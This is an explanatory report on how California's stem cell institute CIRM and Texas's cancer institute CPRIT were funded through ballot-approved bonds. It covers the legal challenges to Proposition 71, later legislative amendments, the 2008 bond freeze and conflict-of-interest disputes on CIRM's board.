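# State research institutes funded by ballot measure: California's CIRM, Texas's CPRIT and later cases

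## State bonds, appropriations and ballot measures

Since 2004, voters in California and Texas have approved billions of dollars for state institutes that give grants to medical researchers. In 2004, California voters passed Proposition 71, which created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) to fund stem cell and gene therapy research and let the state borrow $3 billion for it. They approved another $5.5 billion in 2020. Texas voters approved the Cancer Prevention and Research Institute of Texas (CPRIT) in 2007 and raised its borrowing limit to $6 billion in 2019.

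Legislators approve most public research money in the United States one budget at a time, and they can cut it in the next. The backers of a ballot measure hope to secure funding for about ten years with a single vote, and to protect it from a legislature that has a deficit to close or dislikes the science. The same reasoning could apply to other research that takes many years, including work on the safety of AI systems. How much protection a measure provides depends on state finance rules that few voters look at, and California's rules differ from Texas's at almost every step.

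### How a state normally pays for research

A state agency needs an appropriation to spend money from the treasury. The California Department of Finance's *Finance Glossary of Accounting and Budgeting Terms* defines an appropriation as authorization for a specific agency to spend from a specific fund for a specific purpose. The yearly Budget Act provides about 65 percent of all spending authority in California, according to the department's *Reading the Budget Act*. The legislature must pass the budget bill by June 15, and the governor can then reduce or strike single items. Appropriations in the act normally last one year. Texas budgets for two years at a time, and *Article VIII, § 6* of the Texas Constitution prohibits appropriations for any longer period.

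A four-year research program funded by annual appropriation has to be included in four California budgets. Legislators can end it by leaving its line out of the budget, without repealing a law or arguing against the program. Money already committed by contract is safer because a California agency usually has two more years to pay those bills. Any balance left after that returns to the fund it came from.

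A continuous appropriation is a standing permission to spend without a new act of the legislature each year. It may cover a fixed sum, a share of a tax or an amount set by a formula. According to the California Department of Finance's *Government Code Budget Glossary*, continuous appropriations were originally due to lapse on July 1, 1984, but a clause in the Budget Act has postponed the date by a year every year since. Some statutes contain exceptions, and a continuous appropriation in the state constitution does not depend on the yearly clause.

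### How a general obligation bond works

A general obligation bond is a loan from investors to the state, which repays it with interest from general tax revenue. The Legislative Analyst's Office, California's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, compares this to a family mortgage in its *Overview of State Bond Debt* (2026) and says states usually use such bonds for bridges, dams, prisons and schools. Research grants are an unusual use because taxpayers are still repaying the debt twenty years later, and most grants don't leave them a building.

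Under the California Constitution's *Article XVI Public Finance* (2026), the legislature may not take on more than $300,000 of debt without voter approval, except to pay for war or insurrection. The law that voters approve must name a single purpose, and the state may spend the borrowed money only on that purpose.

Voter approval of a California bond act does not itself raise cash. Each act sets up a finance committee, which must authorize every sale before the state treasurer can sell bonds, as the California Department of General Services explains in *General Obligation (GO) Bonds* (2017). Twice a year the Department of Finance asks agencies how much cash their bond programs will need, so the treasurer sells bonds in batches. A batch often funds several programs. The California State Treasurer's Office issued $7.7 billion of general obligation bonds in the fiscal year covered by its 2025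 debt report. Of that, $3.5 billion refinanced older bonds, and the rest went to stem cell research, housing, schools, roads, water and parks. Between sales the treasurer can also raise cash with commercial paper, short-term notes that the state later pays off with bond money.

The proceeds go into a separate account, from which the institute pays its grants. The state then owes debt service, the regular payments of principal and interest. In California these payments come from the General Fund, which also pays for most schools, health care and prisons. They total about $6 billion a year for all bonds. Debt service has a continuous appropriation and ranks ahead of every other state obligation except public schools and public higher education. Texas protects its lenders in a similar way, by paying debt service on CPRIT's bonds from the first money to reach the treasury each year that the constitution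 has not assigned elsewhere.

That protection covers only the investors, since a legislature in financial trouble has almost no way to skip a payment on bonds it has already sold. Researchers waiting for the next bond sale have a much weaker claim.

A state can borrow and spend bond money years after voters authorize it. Suppose voters approve a $100 million bond for research on soil bacteria, and the treasurer sells $30 million of it in the second year and $40 million more by the fifth. The state has then borrowed $70 million of the $100 million authorized.

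| Invented example, $ million | Authorized | Borrowed | Promised in grants | Paid to laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day after the election | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of year 2 | 100 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| End of year 5 | 100 | 70 | 65 | 50 |

This can fairly be called a $100 million program throughout, but at the end of year 2 the state owes interest on only $30 million, and laboratories have received $10 million. If the state lost its authority to sell the remaining bonds that day, $70 million of research would never happen, but the state would not have broken a commitment to any lender or grant holder. Taxpayers keep paying for the bonds for decades after the last laboratory's grant ends.

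California voters approved $5.5 billion in bonds for stem cell research in 2020. Nearly six years later, on June 30, 2026, the state had yet to sell $4.03 billion of them, almost three quarters of the total, according to the California Department of Finance's *Statement of General Obligation Bond & Commercial Paper Debt* (2026). The department proposed selling about $386 million in the second half of 2026 and $278 million in the first half of 2027.

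### Initiatives, referrals and who can change them

A bond or an institute can reach the ballot in two ways. Voters can propose an initiative by collecting signatures, without the legislature, or the legislature can pass a measure and submit it to the voters, which is called a legislative referral. Under *Article II, § 8* of the California Constitution, an initiative can propose either a statute or a constitutional amendment. A statute requires signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, while an amendment requires 8 percent.

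An initiative statute is ordinary law, but under the California Constitution's *Article II*, the legislature can amend or repeal it only with the voters' approval, unless the initiative itself permits otherwise. Gigafact, a fact-checking site, counted 21 states that allow initiative statutes. In 11 of them, legislators can alter or repeal these statutes at any time, while California is one of only two that require a new popular vote by default. According to Ballotpedia's *Legislative alteration*, Alaska's legislature may amend an initiative at any time by simple majority but must wait two years to repeal it.

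California's default is strict, but the people who draft an initiative can decide how far to relax it. Proposition 22, a 2020 measure on app-based drivers, let the legislature make changes consistent with the measure's purpose, but only by a vote of seven eighths of the members. Proposition 71 also allowed the legislature to make changes, after a waiting period and by a large majority.

An initiative that amends the constitution is harder to undo, because the legislature cannot change the constitution on its own, whatever the majority; it can only propose another amendment to the voters. But sponsors of a research bond cannot use a constitutional amendment for the borrowing, because since 1962 California has barred amendments that provide for state bonds. A statute or bond act must authorize the bonds, even if the same measure also writes a research institute into the constitution.

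California's legislature needs a two-thirds vote in each house to refer a bond to the ballot, which means 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, according to Ballotpedia's *California Public College Bond Measure (2026)*. A majority of voters must then approve it. The legislature can later reduce the authorized amount to as low as the amount the state has already borrowed, or repeal the law if the state has borrowed nothing. Once the state has issued bonds, the law must remain in force until the state has repaid them.

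Texas has no statewide initiative. The Texas Constitution's *Article 3. Legislative Department* gives all legislative power to the Senate and the House, so citizens cannot put a research fund on the ballot by petition. Legislators have to propose it, and for a constitutional amendment, *Article 17. Mode of Amending the Constitution of This State* requires the approval of two thirds of all members elected to each house, or 100 of 150 representatives and 21 of 31 senators. The governor cannot veto the resolution because it goes straight to the secretary of state. The amendment then passes if it wins a majority of the votes cast. By 2024, voters had adopted 530 of the 714 amendments the legislature had proposed and defeated 181, according to County Progress (2025), a magazine for Texas county officials.

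Legislators can change a Texas amendment only by going through the same process again, so CPRIT may be better protected than California's institute, depending largely on the amendment's wording. Under the constitution's text, as published by the Texas Legislative Council, the legislature "shall establish" CPRIT and "may authorize" up to $6 billion of bonds for it. Legislators must therefore maintain a cancer institute but do not have to give it any bond money.

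### Where the money can stop after the vote

After voters approve a measure, grants can still go unpaid if a lawsuit blocks the funding, the bonds aren't sold, the proceeds aren't appropriated, the measure is repealed or the money runs out.

Opponents of a bond measure can hold up the money for years by suing over it, even if they eventually lose, because investors are reluctant to lend while a court might still declare the loan void. In Texas, nobody can contest CPRIT's bonds once the attorney general has approved them, the comptroller has registered them and the buyers have received them, so opponents have reason to sue before the first sale. They can also bring an election contest, a lawsuit that challenges the validity of the result. The Texas Legislative Council noted that several amendments from November 2023, including those for a water fund and a broadband fund, were subject to an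 election contest still pending on February 1, 2024.

Bond sales depend on officials' decisions and on room in the budget. A California finance committee can decline to authorize a sale, or the treasurer can wait for a better market. CPRIT's bonds have a yearly ceiling of $300 million, so borrowing the full $6 billion would take at least twenty years. Texas also has a general debt limit, and California has no comparable cap. Texas legislators may not authorize new debt if yearly debt service on all debt payable from general revenue would exceed 5 percent of average general revenue over the previous three years. They must count bonds that voters have authorized but the state has not yet sold.

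After a bond sale, the institute still needs legal permission to spend the proceeds. In California, voters can grant it in the bond act itself, because a ballot measure can make an appropriation. Texans have done the same for some programs through the state constitution, which lets agencies use the Texas agricultural fund and the park development fund "without further appropriation". The constitution's section on CPRIT has no such phrase, and the legislature appropriates the institute's bond proceeds in each two-year budget, in the same vote as other agencies' money. Refusing the appropriation would save only future debt service and would not free cash for other programs.

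Repeal can be complete or partial. In 1987 the Texas legislature proposed a constitutional fund for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator. Voters repealed the fund in 1997, four years after Congress had cancelled the machine. California's legislature more often reduces bond authorizations than repeals them. In 2012 it passed a single statute that reduced the authorized amounts of eight old bond acts for schools, libraries, parks, wildlife and drinking water.

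The legislature's power to reduce unsold debt is less clear when the bond came from an initiative. The clause granting that power refers to laws that legislators passed and sent to the voters, and the rule on initiative statutes suggests that the power does not extend to initiative bonds. Yet one of the eight acts that were cut, the wildlife and parks bond of 1988, had been an initiative, which suggests that the restriction is not absolute. That cut was small, though, so it is weak evidence of whether a court would let the legislature cancel billions of dollars for a research program that was still running.

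A bond-funded institute can run out of money even if nobody opposes it. A bond act authorizes a fixed sum, and once the state has borrowed and granted it, the institute must win another vote or close. By June 2026, only $18.4 million of the $3 billion in bonds authorized for CIRM in 2004 remained unsold. The Legislative Analyst's Office noted in *A.G. File No. 2025-026* (2025) that CIRM's research could continue after its original money ran out because voters approved Proposition 14, a $5.5 billion bond measure, in 2020.

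## Proposition 71 and the lawsuits against it, 2004 to 2009

Embryonic stem cells can grow into nearly every type of cell in the body, and researchers hope to use them to replace tissue lost to injury or disease. Scientists usually obtain them by destroying human embryos a few days old, left over from fertility treatment. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal grants for work on existing embryonic cell lines, which are stocks of cells that laboratories can keep growing and share. The administration counted about 60 such lines. Many researchers doubted that the approved lines were good enough, and anyone who wanted to work on newer ones needed other funding.

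California's legislature blocked a billion-dollar proposal to fund stem cell research. Robert Klein, a real-estate developer from Palo Alto whose son had diabetes and whose mother had Alzheimer's disease, then wrote an initiative and led the campaign for it. He gave $3 million of the roughly $25 million the campaign raised. Opponents included the Roman Catholic Church, the Green Party and the California Nurses Association, and their campaign groups raised almost $400,000. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger endorsed the measure two weeks before the election, although the Republican Party opposed it. Proposition 71 passed on November 2, 2004, with 59 percent of the vote, according to CIRM's *Our History*.

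### What the constitution protects

Klein's initiative combined a constitutional amendment with a much longer statute. The amendment, Article XXXV, has seven short sections as reprinted in the Institute of Medicine's *Proposition 71* (2013). It creates CIRM, sets out its purposes and establishes a right to conduct stem cell research in California, including research on embryonic cells. It also bars CIRM from funding the cloning of human beings and exempts its staff from civil service rules.

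Section 4 of the article continuously appropriates all funds authorized for CIRM, so they do not depend on the yearly Budget Act. It also bars the legislature and the governor from moving them to another purpose.

The article does not specify a funding amount. It allows CIRM to use state bonds but does not require the state to sell any. If bond sales stopped permanently, CIRM would keep its place in the constitution and its authority to spend bond money, but would have none to spend.

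The statute specifies the $3 billion in bonds, as California requires. The state could issue up to $350 million of them in any calendar year from 2005, and any unused amount carried over to later years. The stated aim was to borrow an average of $295 million a year for ten years. CIRM could spend up to 3 percent of the proceeds on general administration and another 3 percent on running its grant programs, and up to 10 percent could go to laboratory buildings. Klein tried to spare the state budget at first by having bond proceeds cover the interest through the end of 2009, after which the General Fund would pay it.

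Three of the six members of the finance committee for these bonds are CIRM's chair and two other CIRM board members whom the chair selects, so CIRM has half the votes on its own borrowing. The other three are the state treasurer, the controller and the director of finance.

The rest of the statute sets up the panels that review grant applications and CIRM's 29-member governing board, the Independent Citizens' Oversight Committee (ICOC), whose makeup drew criticism from the start. Section 8 of the initiative lets legislators amend these parts without going back to the voters, beginning in the third full calendar year after the measure's adoption. An amendment needs the votes of 70 percent of the members of each house and the governor's signature. It must also help CIRM further the purposes of its grant and loan programs, and the final bill must be public for at least 14 days before each house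 passes it.

| Part of Proposition 71 | Type of law | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| CIRM's existence, the right to do research, the continuous appropriation | Constitution | Voters only |
| The $3 billion, the yearly cap, the finance committee | Statute (bond provisions) | Voters only |
| The board, staffing, grant review, audits | Statute (other provisions) | Voters, or 70 percent of each house with the governor's signature |

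Legislators needed 70 percent of each house, or 56 votes in the Assembly and 28 in the Senate, to raise CIRM's original limit of 50 employees on their own. They needed only 54 and 27 votes to put a constitutional amendment abolishing CIRM on the ballot.

Section 8 does not let legislators amend the bond provisions, which weakens any argument that they could cancel CIRM's unsold bonds on their own.

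### The lawsuits

Two taxpayer groups, People's Advocate and the National Tax Limitation Foundation, first took their case directly to the California Supreme Court, which denied the petition but left them free to sue elsewhere. They filed in Alameda County on April 6, 2005, with lawyers from the Life Legal Defense Foundation, an anti-abortion group. On July 8 a third organization, the California Family Bioethics Council, filed a separate suit asking a court to declare Proposition 71 and its bonds invalid. By then the finance committee had authorized the full $3 billion. Judge Bonnie Sabraw tried the two cases together in February and March 2006 and ruled for the state in May.

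The plaintiffs appealed and lost again in February 2007. The California Court of Appeal's opinion, *California Family Bioethics Council v. California Institute for Regenerative Medicine* (2007), sets out each claim in detail. The plaintiffs' case was hard to win because California courts uphold an initiative unless it is "clearly, positively, and unmistakably" unconstitutional.

The most serious claim concerned control of the money. The California Constitution forbids the state to give treasury money to any institution outside the state's "exclusive management and control". People's Advocate conceded that CIRM was a legitimate state body, since the constitution had created it, but challenged the ICOC, which it described as a private group of university executives and patient advocates with the power to give away public money. No auditor, treasurer or other state official could change or cancel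 a grant once the board had approved it.

That last point was largely correct, and CIRM's supporters regarded this independence as an advantage. The Court of Appeal held that the constitution did not require officials to have such a power. The judges read the clause to mean that the state must be able to define the public purpose of the spending and make sure the money goes to it, but need not second-guess the experts on which grants deserve funding.

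The judges also rejected the claim that the ICOC was a separate private body, since it was CIRM's governing board. Elected officials appointed or nominated 24 of its 29 members, and the heads of University of California campuses appointed the other five. The court contrasted the ICOC with a Fresno authority that another appeals court had struck down in 1995. Private organizations chose 11 of that authority's 13 directors, and it could levy taxes. It did not matter to the court that officials could not dismiss ICOC members before their terms ended, because several other state commissions work the same way.

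Proposition 71 also set rules for CIRM's spending, and the state controller could refuse to pay a grant that broke them. A taxpayer could ask a judge to stop an illegal payment. CIRM had to hold public meetings, publish annual reports and commission a yearly financial audit, which the controller reviewed. At the trial, witnesses testified that the board and its panels had held more than 40 public meetings, and that the board often changed its scientific reviewers' grant recommendations.

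The ruling makes Proposition 71 a fairly good model for other research measures. However, the court did not decide whether a place in the constitution alone would have satisfied the control requirement, so dropping the audits and public appointments would be risky. The judges also mentioned the legislature's power to amend the statute when they described the state's control over CIRM, so a measure that shut legislators out completely would lack one of the features that helped Proposition 71 survive.

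The Bioethics Council's other claims were weaker:

- **More than one subject.** A California initiative may cover only a single subject, and the Council objected that CIRM could also fund "other vital research opportunities", write its own conflict rules and regulate research. The court found all of this reasonably related to stem cell research and its funding.
- **Misleading ballot materials.** The Council argued that the voter guide had understated the interest on the bonds by $423 million. That figure came from a letter by the state treasurer about the extra cost if the state could sell only taxable bonds for the research. The guide's own figure of $3 billion in interest was openly an estimate, and it described any savings on health care as unknown.
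- **Conflicts of interest.** Many board members worked for universities and institutes that would apply for grants. The judges replied that voters had accepted this in return for expertise, and that members could not take part in decisions on grants to their own employers.

The court denied a rehearing in March 2007. On May 16 the California Supreme Court declined to review the case, with only Justice Joyce Kennard voting to hear it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *State Supreme Court Rejects Challenge, Clearing Way for Stem Cell Bond Initiative* (2007). Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reported that lawyers on both sides agreed the plaintiffs could not continue in federal court because their central argument concerned state law.

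### What the delay cost

The plaintiffs lost in every court, but their suits kept CIRM out of the bond market until October 2007, nearly three years after the election. After the trial court's ruling, Dana Cody, a lawyer for the Life Legal Defense Foundation, said the delay had already achieved some of the group's aims, according to The Scientist's *California stem cell program is legal*.

The delay did not reduce the $3 billion, and under the carry-over rule the state could make up the missed borrowing later. By the end of 2007 it could have issued as much as $1.05 billion in bonds, but it had sold only $250 million. The loss to research was smaller than this $800 million gap, because a new agency could not have spent so much so soon. Proposition 71 limited new research commitments to 5.6 percent of the research budget in the first year of grant-making and 9.4 percent in the second, or very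 roughly $150 million and $250 million. By February 2007 CIRM had approved about $39 million in training grants and $45 million in research grants.

The lawsuits also shortened the relief planned for the state budget. The state could pay interest from bond proceeds only until December 31, 2009, regardless of when it sold the bonds. Klein had planned for about five years of relief, and the state got a little over two. Researchers may have benefited slightly, since paying interest from the proceeds would have left less money for grants.

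### Notes from philanthropists and a loan from the governor

Proposition 71 provided a $3 million start-up loan from the General Fund, enough to open an office but not to run a grant program. At its first meeting, the finance committee approved the $3 billion in bonds and $200 million in bond anticipation notes, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that had opposed the measure. Bond anticipation notes are short-term debt that the state repays from a later bond sale.

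While the lawsuits were pending, CIRM turned to philanthropists to buy notes. Consumer Watchdog wrote at the time that the buyers would get their money back with up to 5 percent interest if the state won, and that the notes would become donations if it lost.

In April 2006 six individuals and foundations bought $14 million of the notes, which paid for the training of 169 scientists at 16 institutions. A second group bought $31 million in November, as CIRM's *$181 Million Headed For Stem Cell Institute* (2006) announced. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation bought the most, at $10 million. Gordon Moore personally, the Packard Foundation and the Sandler family's foundation each bought $5 million.

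Most of the bridge money came from the state. California Healthline's *Governor Orders $150M Loan to Stem Cell Agency* reported that Schwarzenegger ordered a loan of up to $150 million from the General Fund on July 20, 2006. Bush had vetoed a bill to expand federal funding for stem cell research the day before. The governor said the trial court's ruling gave him the confidence to release the money. Phil Angelides, the state treasurer and Schwarzenegger's Democratic opponent in that year's election, called the loan a "smokescreen" for the governor's earlier support of Bush, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Takes Lead in Stem Cell Efforts*.

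Schwarzenegger did not need the legislature's approval because the bond act lets the director of finance, who works for the governor, advance General Fund money to CIRM, up to the amount of bonds that the finance committee has authorized but the state has not yet sold. CIRM repays the advance, with interest, from bond sales. If the courts had struck down the bonds, CIRM would have lost that source of repayment, so taxpayers took much the same risk as the philanthropists.

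The clause worked only because the governor wanted to use it. California Stem Cell Report's *The $150 Million CIRM Bailout, Politics and Oversight* (2006), a post on a blog that follows the agency, noted that the rescue was awkward for Klein, by then CIRM's chair, because he had stressed the agency's independence from politicians in Sacramento. A governor who opposed the research could have legally refused the loan, and CIRM would have had only $45 million in notes.

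With the loan, officials expected CIRM's spending to rise from $18.7 million in fiscal year 2005–06 to $182.2 million in 2006–07 (State of California, 2007). The loan also allowed the board to increase its first round of research grants in February 2007 from a planned $24 million to about $45 million, according to CIRM.

The state finally sold its first $250 million of stem cell bonds in October 2007. CIRM's *Treasurer Lockyer Announces Results of First Stem Cell Research Bond Sale* reports an interest rate of 5.168 percent, 1.15 percentage points more than the federal government was paying on three-year notes. Individuals bought $102.8 million of the bonds, more than three times what the treasurer's office had expected. CIRM used $48 million of the proceeds to repay the philanthropists and kept the rest for research grants.

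### The legislature tries to change CIRM

Legislators began trying to change the rules within a year of the election. In 2005 they passed SB 18, which would have added performance audits by the state auditor and safeguards for women who donated eggs for research. The vote was 28 to 0 in the Senate, exactly 70 percent of its 40 members, and 72 to 2 in the Assembly. The Center for Genetics and Society reported that Schwarzenegger supported the main provisions but vetoed the bill because he thought it came too early.

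It was unclear when the waiting period ended. The third full calendar year after the 2004 election was 2007, and the legislature's lawyers later read the clause that way. The Court of Appeal gave the date as November 2007, while the governor gave it as 2008 in his veto message. A later bill, SB 771, passed the Senate with over 70 percent, according to Capitol Weekly's *Senate approves stem cell measure*, but did not become law.

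In 2008 Sheila Kuehl, a Democrat, and George Runner, a Republican, tried again with SB 1565. Their bill would have required grant recipients to submit plans for giving low-income Californians access to any drugs from the research. CIRM was already preparing similar rules, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1565 Senate Bill* (2008), but the bill would have written them into statute so that the board could not relax them by itself. It would also have ended the priority for embryonic stem cell research, which was the main reason for creating CIRM.

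CIRM's board opposed the bill unless it was amended. California Stem Cell Report's *SB1565* (2008) reported that the Assembly still passed it 64 to 7, well above the 56 votes it needed. Schwarzenegger vetoed it, arguing that it would undermine "the express intent of Proposition 71", according to BioSpace's *California Governor Schwarzenegger Vetoes Stem Cell Bill*.

Schwarzenegger vetoed both of the bills that reached him. Both had wide support in both parties, and the 70 percent rule had not stopped them. The legislature can normally override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but Section 8 requires the governor's signature on any amendment to Proposition 71, so an override probably would not have been enough.

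The rule probably mattered more in 2010, when CIRM itself needed a change in the law. The statute limited it to 50 employees, and only the legislature or the voters could lift that limit. Senator Elaine Alquist's bill, SB 1064, removed it but also included reforms that the Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog, had recommended the year before. CIRM first opposed the bill and then negotiated. Holton-Hodson and Ross (2011), in *Status of SB 1064 (Alquist), 2009-10*, compared the first and final versions for the committee that oversees CIRM's finances:

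| Issue | As introduced | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of chair and vice chair | Four years | Six years, as before |
| Nomination of chair and vice chair | By the board alone | By elected state officials, as before |
| Performance audit | Every year, commissioned by the controller | Every three years, commissioned by CIRM |
| Limit of 50 employees | Removed | Removed |

Schwarzenegger signed the bill on September 30, 2010, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Senate Bill No. 1064* (2013). CIRM got the staff it wanted and avoided most of the outside control. The new audits did not have to examine its scientific performance. Legislators still won some changes that had been vetoed in 2008, including the requirement for drug-access plans. CIRM also had to publish how each board member voted, and some grant recipients had to pay the state 25 percent of their licensing revenue above $500,000.

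The 70 percent rule does not fully explain why legislators accepted so much less in 2010, since a large majority had been willing to act against CIRM's wishes in 2008. CIRM's support was still useful, because 13 of the 40 senators could block an amendment by voting no or not voting. A bill also had to further CIRM's own purposes, which gave opponents a possible ground for a lawsuit.

### The 2008–09 freeze

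During the financial crisis of 2008, California ran short of cash and had trouble selling bonds. In December the Pooled Money Investment Board, which manages the state's short-term cash, stopped making the loans that kept bond-funded projects going between sales. The freeze affected roads, schools and parks across the state and did not require officials to take a position on stem cells.

Article XXXV offered CIRM little help because its continuous appropriation protected cash CIRM already had but could not bring in more. Under Proposition 71, CIRM could ask the Pooled Money Investment Board for a loan, but the board could refuse. CIRM had no vote on the board, whose members were the treasurer, the controller and the director of finance. A General Fund loan like the one in 2006 was hardly realistic when the General Fund was running out of cash.

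California returned to the bond market with large sales in the spring of 2009. The freeze had not reduced CIRM's $3 billion, because the carry-over rule allowed any missed borrowing to take place later. For several months, however, CIRM's access to new money had depended on the state's credit and on three officials it did not control.

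## Conflicts of interest on the board of California's stem cell institute

The California Court of Appeal ruled in 2007 that people from institutions applying for CIRM's grants could sit on its governing board. The ruling settled the legal question, but critics still thought the arrangement was a bad way to hand out public money. Four outside bodies reviewed CIRM between 2007 and 2012. In 2013 the board changed who could vote on grants, but the universities and institutes kept their seats.

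### Who held the 29 seats

Klein's initiative reserved most of the seats for particular kinds of institution or for advocates of patients with particular diseases. The text of Proposition 71 reprinted by the Institute of Medicine divides them like this:

| Seats | Held by | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Executives of University of California campuses with medical schools | The chancellor of each campus |
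| 4 | Executives of other California universities | Governor, lieutenant governor, treasurer and controller, one each |
| 4 | Executives of nonprofit research institutes | The same four officials, one each |
| 4 | Executives of life science companies | The same four officials, one each |
| 10 | Patient advocates | The same four officials, two each; legislative leaders, one each |
| 2 | Chair and vice chair | The board, from the four officials' nominees |

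The eligibility requirements limited the university and institute seats to large research centers. A university outside the group of five needed a record of managing more than $100 million a year in research grants, and an institute needed a life science research budget of more than $20 million. CIRM could fund only work done in California, so these institutions were bound to be among its main applicants.

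Companies faced a stricter rule. To hold a seat, a company could not, at the time of the appointment, be developing therapies from the main types of stem cell that CIRM was to fund or have applied for CIRM funding. The Little Hoover Commission's *Stem Cell Research* (2009) counted 18 of the 29 board members as representatives of institutions eligible for grants.

Section 1090 of California's Government Code bars a whole board from approving a contract if one member has a financial interest in it. This rule would have left CIRM's board unable to function, but Proposition 71 exempted CIRM as long as the interested member stayed out of the decision. A dean from one university could still vote on a rival university's application, and an advocate for Parkinson's patients could vote on Parkinson's research.

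### From application to vote

CIRM's staff began each round by drafting a call for applications, and the board approved its aims and budget. The applications then went to the Grants Working Group, where 15 scientists from outside California gave each one a score from 1 to 100. The average of these scores became the application's scientific score. Seven patient advocates from the board then joined the scientists to discuss how the applications fitted CIRM's strategy. Together, the scientists and advocates sorted the applications into three tiers: fund, fund if money allows, and do not fund. They could move an application to another tier without changing its score.

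The board made the final decision in public. Members saw each application's number, score and summary, but not the applicant's name. They could move individual applications between tiers before voting on the recommended ones as a block.

*Institute of Medicine Committee Report on CIRM* (Harrison 2013), a memo by the board's lawyer, describes the recusal rules for both reviewers and board members. Reviewers with a conflict could not open the application and had to leave the room during the discussion. Conflicts included financial ties, co-writing a paper with the applicant in the past year, and a known scientific disagreement with the applicant. At the end of the meeting, reviewers certified under penalty of perjury that they had followed the rules. Board members with a financial interest in an application could stay in the room because the meeting was public, but they could not speak or vote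 on it.

Applications were less anonymous than they appeared. Before each meeting, board members received a list of their own conflicts by application number, so university executives could probably tell which applications came from their own university. Lawyers also announced recusals at the meetings, which gave everyone else a hint about where the applications came from. Applicants who petitioned the board or spoke during public comment identified themselves.

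So many board members had conflicts of interest that only a few were left to make some very large decisions. Proposition 71 required a majority of the members eligible to vote on an application, rather than of all 29. The Little Hoover Commission found that in one case seven members decided on $271 million for laboratory buildings. At a two-day meeting in December 2008, all but six board members had a conflict with at least one application.

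Michael Klausner, a Stanford law professor, told the commission that members with conflicts of interest can be useful on a board, but recusals should be rare. The commission worried about logrolling, in which members vote for each other's institutions. Recusal can't prevent that, since members step aside only when they have a conflict of their own. The commission had no evidence of such a deal, but the minutes did not show how individual members had voted, so outsiders could not easily look for one.

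### Where the money went

By April 2009 CIRM had awarded $693.9 million. More than 80 percent had gone to institutions with representatives on the board, according to the commission's analysis. The ten University of California campuses together received about $353 million, Stanford $101 million and the University of Southern California $49 million.

Grants to institutions with board seats are weak evidence of favoritism, because Proposition 71 gave those seats to the state's leading research centers, which almost any funder of California stem cell research would have supported. The commission thought that a board with no ties to these institutions would very likely have chosen the same ones.

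The board's departures from its reviewers' advice would be a better test for vote trading. By April 2009, CIRM had approved 295 grants, and the board had changed the reviewers' recommendations 56 times, mostly to fund extra applications from the middle tier. It had rejected only three applications from the top tier. If members were trading votes, the effect should appear among the extra awards. The commission noted that the data for tracking these changes was not readily available.

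### Letters, a ranch and a new job

In the best-known early violation, a board member contested CIRM's decision to deny a grant to a doctor affiliated with his own institute. CIRM had approved $638,000 for David Smotrich, a fertility doctor affiliated with the Burnham Institute in La Jolla, but withdrew its approval because only full-time employees could receive the money, according to The Scientist. On August 2, 2007, John Reed, the Burnham's president and a member of CIRM's board, sent CIRM's staff a six-and-a-half-page letter warning that the denial would set a "dangerous precedent". California Stem Cell Report (2007) obtained the letter through a public records request and reported that Klein, the board's chair, had suggested that Reed write it.

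John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog and the state controller, John Chiang, both asked the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's ethics agency, to investigate. The agency sent Reed a warning letter in January 2009 (*Burnham's Reed Warned by State Ethics Agency on Conflict of Interest*, California Stem Cell Report, 2009). According to Consumer Watchdog, the agency concluded that Reed had meant to influence a decision that could affect his economic interests. It also noted that, by law, that decision could not be appealed or changed. It did not fine him, although the law allowed penalties of up to $5,000 per violation.

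Other members also misjudged the rules. In December 2007 CIRM disqualified ten applications because board members had written letters of recommendation for them. CIRM's interim president said the violations were innocent, since four members had thought such letters were part of their work as deans or institute heads. This explanation is plausible, and it shows the difficulty of having such people on the board, since helping their institutions win grants was part of their jobs.

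The 2013 case involved an outside reviewer, Leroy Hood, a genomics expert from Seattle. In February, he helped review applications for a large genomics program, including a $24 million proposal from Stanford that named Irv Weissman, the head of Stanford's stem cell institute. Hood and Weissman were close friends and owned a ranch together in Montana. California Stem Cell Report (2014) recounted that Hood had not disclosed this and that CIRM's staff didn't notice until another reviewer raised it. San Francisco Magazine had already written about the ranch and the friendship in 2008, according to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

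CIRM disclosed the violation to legislative leaders in letters dated April 2. It told them that Weissman would have received $11,000 over five years, but that the proposal also included three research projects at Stanford, according to California Stem Cell Report (2013). In a memo that October, staff called the violation "inadvertent and highly technical", according to a California Stem Cell Report (2013) article on proposed changes to the conflict rules.

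California Stem Cell Report (2014) wrote that the reviewers, for the first time in CIRM's history, sent none of the genomics applications to the board and did not publicly explain why. Hood's conflict therefore did not lead to an award in that session, but it showed how much CIRM relied on reviewers to declare their own friendships, which a financial disclosure form would not necessarily reveal. CIRM's president, Alan Trounson, was badly placed to catch the conflict because he had recruited Hood and had been a guest at the ranch.

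In 2014 Trounson left CIRM and joined the board of StemCells Inc., a company working on a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. CIRM's board had awarded the company $20 million in September 2012. Klein, who was no longer chair, had lobbied for the award, according to The Sacramento Bee's *More Conflicts Come to Light at Stem Cell Institute* (2013). Trounson's move does not prove that he had favored the company while at CIRM, but recusal is little help when a conflict becomes visible only after the decision. The CIRM rules that Harrison had listed in 2013 barred staff from reviewing a former employer's applications for a year but did not deal with future employers.

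### What the four reviews found

The Bureau of State Audits reported in February 2007 that CIRM's rules for reviewers followed those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, and were sometimes stricter. For example, NIH considered reviewers to have a conflict if they could receive more than $10,000 a year from the applicant's institution, while CIRM set the limit at $5,000. The auditors also recommended changes to CIRM's conflict policies, and CIRM made them.

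Chiang ordered his own review on November 27, 2007, the day he referred the Reed case to the ethics agency. The California State Controller's Office's *Review of Conflict-of-Interest Policies, Grant Administration, Administrative Expenses, and Expenditures* (2008) covered the 18 months to the end of 2007. His staff examined 49 of CIRM's 159 grants. They traced the paperwork for one reviewers' meeting and one board meeting to test the conflict procedures. They agreed with the earlier audit that the policies matched or exceeded NIH's, and found that CIRM had followed them, except that specialists who joined review meetings by telephone had not signed the post-meeting form certifying that they had kept to the rules. CIRM began collecting those signatures in April 2008.

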